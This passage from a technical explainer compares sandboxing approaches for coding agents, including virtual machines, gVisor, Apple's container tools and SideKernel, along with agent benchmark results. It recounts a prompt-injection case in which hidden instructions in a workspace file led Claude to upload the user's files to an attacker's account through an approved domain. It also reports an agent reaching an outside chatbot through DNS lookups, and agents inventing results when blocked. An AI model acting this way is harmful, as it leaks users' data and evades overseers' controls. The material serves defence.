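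As a simple test, Ana can run her project's build and tests inside the sandbox before she starts an agent there. Whatever breaks is also likely to slow the agent down and make its run more expensive.

### Time, memory and open networks

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts. Rebuilding tools takes longer than installing them, but the tasks kept their original deadlines. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from a handful of tasks. Three of the five tasks it names are among the 32 whose reference solutions broke in Boundary-Bench. Longer deadlines would probably recover some of the lost successes.

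Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a narrower experiment that varied only the memory and processor limits, in six steps, and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the tightest and loosest settings, about half of what Boundary-Bench's agents lost with root. This design isolates one cause better than Boundary-Bench's strictest level does. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to recalibrate time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0.

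An unrestricted baseline can also be too high, because an agent with an open network may look up the answer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) examined 439 runs of DeepSeek and Qwen models on software bugs with published fixes. The agent fetched the fix in 312 of those runs. Among scored runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for video games, four of five agent setups retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with an open network than without one.

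Agents in Boundary-Bench's unrestricted runs could also look up answers. But even the strictest level allows access to GitHub, so agents could look up some answers at every level, and lookups probably explain little of the drop in performance.

### Agents that don't know the rules

Boundary-Bench never tests agents that know their limits in advance, so it can't show how many failures a sentence of explanation would have prevented. Cursor's agents retried blocked commands less often when told why they were blocked, and explaining refusals also improved ActPlane's results. Two more experiments from 2026 also suggest that explanations help, though they used much smaller models than most of those in Boundary-Bench.

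*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave two Qwen3 models six coding tasks that depended on data they weren't allowed to read. When a software layer changed how the error reached the model, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without that layer, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and made up a result in 33%, while the other did each in 50%. Six tasks per model is a tiny sample. An invented result is worse for Ana than an agent that gives up, because she may not notice it.

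*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without explanations in customer-service tasks. A checker tested each tool call against formal rules before the call ran. Five Qwen models averaged 72.7% success without the checker, 68.9% when it refused without a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Explanations also reduced repeated calls. But each task ran only once per condition, so the two-point gain may be noise. The largest model also did worse with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%).

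Enforcement is still needed when instructions are clear, because clear instructions are often incomplete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given underspecified tasks mostly guessed what they were allowed to do, and crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

If Ana describes the limits to her agent, the description has to match what the operating system enforces. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) put a policy check in front of a sandbox and tried 54 harmless tasks. After the researchers corrected their scoring errors, 48 tasks went through. The policy check wrongly refused none of the 54. The remaining refusals occurred because the check allowed writing to the workspace and the temporary directory, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working directory.

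## Claude Cowork: moving the agent's code into a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs the model's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. This protects the user's computer from kernel flaws better than the sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do. But the virtual machine doesn't stop the agent from sending files to a server it is allowed to contact, and an outside researcher showed that Cowork could leak files this way.

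### What a shared kernel leaves exposed

SELinux, seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap and separate accounts all restrict programs that share one kernel with the rest of the computer. If a permitted system call exposes a flaw in that kernel, a hostile program may be able to take over the kernel and bypass every rule it enforces.

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel's encryption code dating from 2017, let an ordinary user become root. A program in a container could use it to reach the host, according to UCLA's *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* notes that blocking it with seccomp required a custom filter, which suggests that common default filters let through the system call it used.

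Kernel developers merged a fix on 1 April 2026, but Linux distributions were still releasing it when UCLA reported attacks on 30 April. The next day, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) urged organisations to act quickly. During those weeks, even perfect rules for her agent could have left Ana exposed to a malicious package it installed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists several similar flaws from 2026, including Dirty Frag and Dirty Decrypt, which both have public exploit code.

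A different kernel doesn't protect against the other danger, which is that an agent can do harm without exploiting any flaw. It can delete files it is allowed to edit or send data to a server it is allowed to contact.

### Putting another kernel in between

gVisor is a program that acts as a kernel for the programs inside its sandbox. Its main component, the Sentry, handles their system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, as gVisor's introduction to its security explains. The Sentry is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, its purpose is to add protection against kernel bugs.

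A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete second kernel, called the guest kernel. If Ana's agent runs `cat ~/project/notes.txt` in one, the read works roughly like this:

1. `cat` makes its usual system calls, and the guest kernel handles them.
2. The guest kernel finds that the file is in a folder shared from Ana's laptop, so it sends a request to a virtual device.
3. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the laptop, receives the request and reads the file from the shared folder.

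If the agent exploits Copy Fail here, it becomes root in the guest. To reach `~/.ssh` on the laptop, it would also need a flaw in the monitor, or in the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on one Linux server. They counted how many different system calls each one made to the host while running a short data-analysis script. They also checked which of 14 kernel features associated with past exploits a program inside the sandbox could reach.

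| Product | Type | Different calls to the host | Calls its seccomp filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter found | 11 |
| gVisor | Kernel in an ordinary program | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| microsandbox | Virtual machine | 25 | No filter found | 11 |
| E2B | Virtual machine | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| Arrakis | Virtual machine | 8 | Not established | 12 |

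Arrakis made the fewest kinds of calls but left the largest number of risky features reachable, one of them because it let programs inside use the processor's virtualisation interface. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and in a virtual machine the exploit may compromise only the guest. Even so, the last column shows that virtual machine products differ a lot in how tightly they are configured.

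gVisor's cost depends on the work. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents at a healthcare company, it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a model. Ana's builds read thousands of files, so she would probably notice the slowdown more. Wang and Zheng also warn that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls.

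Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to isolate the code Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. Each session gets a temporary file system and has no access to the user's computer. Cowork has to work with files on that computer, so Anthropic needed a different design.

### Why Cowork doesn't ask about commands

Claude Code can ask developers to approve commands because most developers can read them, but Cowork's users may not be able to. Anthropic's example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current directory and its subdirectories. Someone who can't read that command has no basis for approving or refusing it, so Anthropic concluded that such users need a fixed boundary that is always on.

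Cowork uses the virtualisation software built into macOS and Windows to run a Linux guest. It shares two folders with the guest: the workspace the user picks and a `.claude` folder. The rest of the user's files don't exist inside the guest. If Ana picked `~/project`, an agent that looked for her SSH keys wouldn't find them, and she wouldn't have to write a rule about them. The agent could still read the `.env` file in the project.

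A shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option suits people who want help with documents but worry about losing them, though an agent that can write to a file may still be able to ruin its contents. Companies can limit which folders their employees share. Cowork also has to resolve symbolic links before checking a path, because a link inside an approved folder could point outside that folder.

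The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain. The guest gets a single-session token with fewer rights, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out.

### Moving the agent loop back out

In Cowork's first version, the guest also ran the agent loop, the part of the harness that sends text to the model and acts on its answers. No process outside the guest could let a command skip the sandbox, whereas the harness in Claude Code can.

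With that design, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the guest. Now, if the guest crashes, Claude can still answer and help find the problem.

Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to the code. That is true of code the model writes, but the loop processes untrusted text. A flaw in the loop could now affect a program running on the user's computer, whereas the first design would have kept the damage inside the virtual machine.

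Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the guest. They were hard to audit there, broke when the guest was updated, and sometimes had to communicate with programs on the host computer. Cowork's sandbox therefore no longer covers these servers, the same gap as in Claude Code. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

Companies also noticed that Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection software, which many of them install to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. The software can detect the virtual machine as a single process but can't monitor what happens inside it. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If the agent instead runs under a separate Windows account, the company's tools can still monitor its processes.

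### Files that left through an approved domain

Cowork sends its network traffic through an egress proxy with a list of approved domains. The list has to include `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's own service. The outside researcher's demonstration went like this:

1. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account.
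2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the workspace.
3. It uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy saw an approved domain and let the upload through, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

Claude read only files the user had shared and contacted only a server on the list, so a stronger boundary around the virtual machine would have made no difference.

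Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the guest, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy accepts only requests with the session token that Cowork gave to this virtual machine, so it rejects requests made with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. Since the proxy runs in the guest, code that took over the guest kernel could presumably bypass it.

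Anthropic now treats each approved domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. Package registries like Ana's allow uploads as well as downloads, so an agent with an attacker's registry token could publish the code in `~/project`. A rule that allows only downloads, which OpenShell's supervisor can apply, would be safer than approving the whole domain.

Looking up a server's name is also a permitted channel. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had used such lookups to reach an outside chatbot. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a virtual machine that can't make these lookups because it has no network card. A program on the host looks up names, checks each connection and adds real credentials to approved requests. Ghosh concedes that this program doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to an allowed server.

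Tracekit Box gives the guest a copy of the project without `.env` or other credential files, and writes the agent's changes to the real project only after a decision on each file. Cowork's agent edits the shared folder directly, which, as with SELinux, leaves Ana unprotected when she builds the project in her own terminal.

### Apple's container tools

In 2025, Apple's *Meet Containerization* introduced a free framework for running Linux containers on a Mac. The framework gives each container its own small virtual machine, whereas earlier tools usually put all containers in one large one, and a folder shared with one container isn't available to the others. Each virtual machine starts with almost no software of its own, which leaves less to attack and update.

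Ana could start a container for her JavaScript project like this:

`container run -t -i --volume /Users/ana/project:/project node sh`

The `--volume` option shares only her project. Her registry rule would still need a proxy.

In June 2026, Apple's *Discover container machines* introduced a kind of virtual machine that keeps installed tools between sessions. The machine copies the user's name and automatically shares files from the Mac. In Apple's demonstration, a shell started from the user's home directory opens in that directory. This is convenient for a developer who works in Linux herself, but an ordinary container is the safer starting point for an agent. Ana should check whether `~/.ssh` is visible before she runs an agent in a container machine.

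Apple promises start times under a second. *Under the hood with Apple's new Containerization framework* (2025), written by a University of Cambridge researcher who had worked on Docker's Mac version, measured 0.733 seconds on a beta release. Unpacking an image with about 113,000 files took nearly ten minutes, compared with a few seconds in Docker. He reported the slow unpacking as a bug, and later releases may be faster.

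He was more critical of the memory use, because a developer may need four or five containers at once and each runs its own kernel. Apple's documentation, in a copy on Mintlify, says its containers use less memory than full virtual machines. But macOS only partly supports reclaiming memory that a guest has freed, so a large build can leave less memory for other programs until the container stops.

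### SideKernel and a survey of sandbox users

Prasakis (2026) built *SideKernel*, a small virtual machine for coding agents on a Mac. If Ana types `sidekernel` in `~/project`, it starts a temporary Linux guest and shares that directory with it. A proxy on the Mac adds her Claude credentials to requests, so the credentials aren't kept in the guest. If the agent needs another file, it can run a command to request access, and Ana approves the request on the Mac.

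SideKernel meets her rule about the keys but not her rule about the registry, because a switch blocks all outside traffic except to `api.anthropic.com` and she can't add the registry as another exception. Files leaked from Cowork through that same domain, so checking the key in each request matters here too.

Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. Of these, 68 used coding agents:

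| Do you use an isolation environment for coding agents? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 26 | 38.2% |
| I used to | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never | 35 | 51.5% |

A third of the 68 respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks the real share of sandbox users is probably much lower. He calls the survey informal and its results anecdotal. The question may also have missed people whose agents ran in a sandbox they hadn't chosen. Codex, which 26 respondents used, turns its sandbox on automatically. Seven of the people who answered "never" gave their agent's built-in sandbox as a reason. The 38.2% is therefore best read as the share who had deliberately set up some isolation.

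Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were about having to set everything up again (eight people), getting the network to work (eight) and sharing files (seven). Only four complained that the sandbox was slow.

Prasakis then tested SideKernel and four similar products on 23 features related to these complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He wrote both SideKernel and the tests. The tests didn't measure startup time or memory use, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review.

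### When a virtual machine is worth it

Startup time matters less when a harness keeps one virtual machine open for the whole task, because the 0.7-second startup then happens only once. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each command would add about 22 seconds. Sandlock starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, over a hundred times faster than Apple's container in the Cambridge test.

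Compatibility is harder to fix. Cursor's developers noted that a Linux guest is no use for building Mac apps, and the Cambridge researcher found that Apple's containers had no access to the Mac's graphics processor. On Ana's Linux laptop, the guest can run the same tools as the host, but she has to install them again.

A virtual machine also adds a guest kernel and a monitor, which each need their own fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that monitor developers usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but products could take more than a year to adopt a new version. E2B's default monitor version for customers who run it themselves hadn't changed in 399 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also warn against trusting a monitor just because it has no published flaws. Microsandbox's monitor has none, but they found no regular automated testing or academic study that would have revealed any.

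OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that applications that run agents use isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users or tasks that must not share data. It also tells developers to limit outgoing traffic and keep credentials outside those environments. This advice suits a server that runs strangers' tasks, where one kernel flaw could expose every customer. On her own laptop, Ana could keep using a process sandbox for everyday edits to code she knows, and switch to a virtual machine when the agent has to install unfamiliar packages or work for hours unattended.
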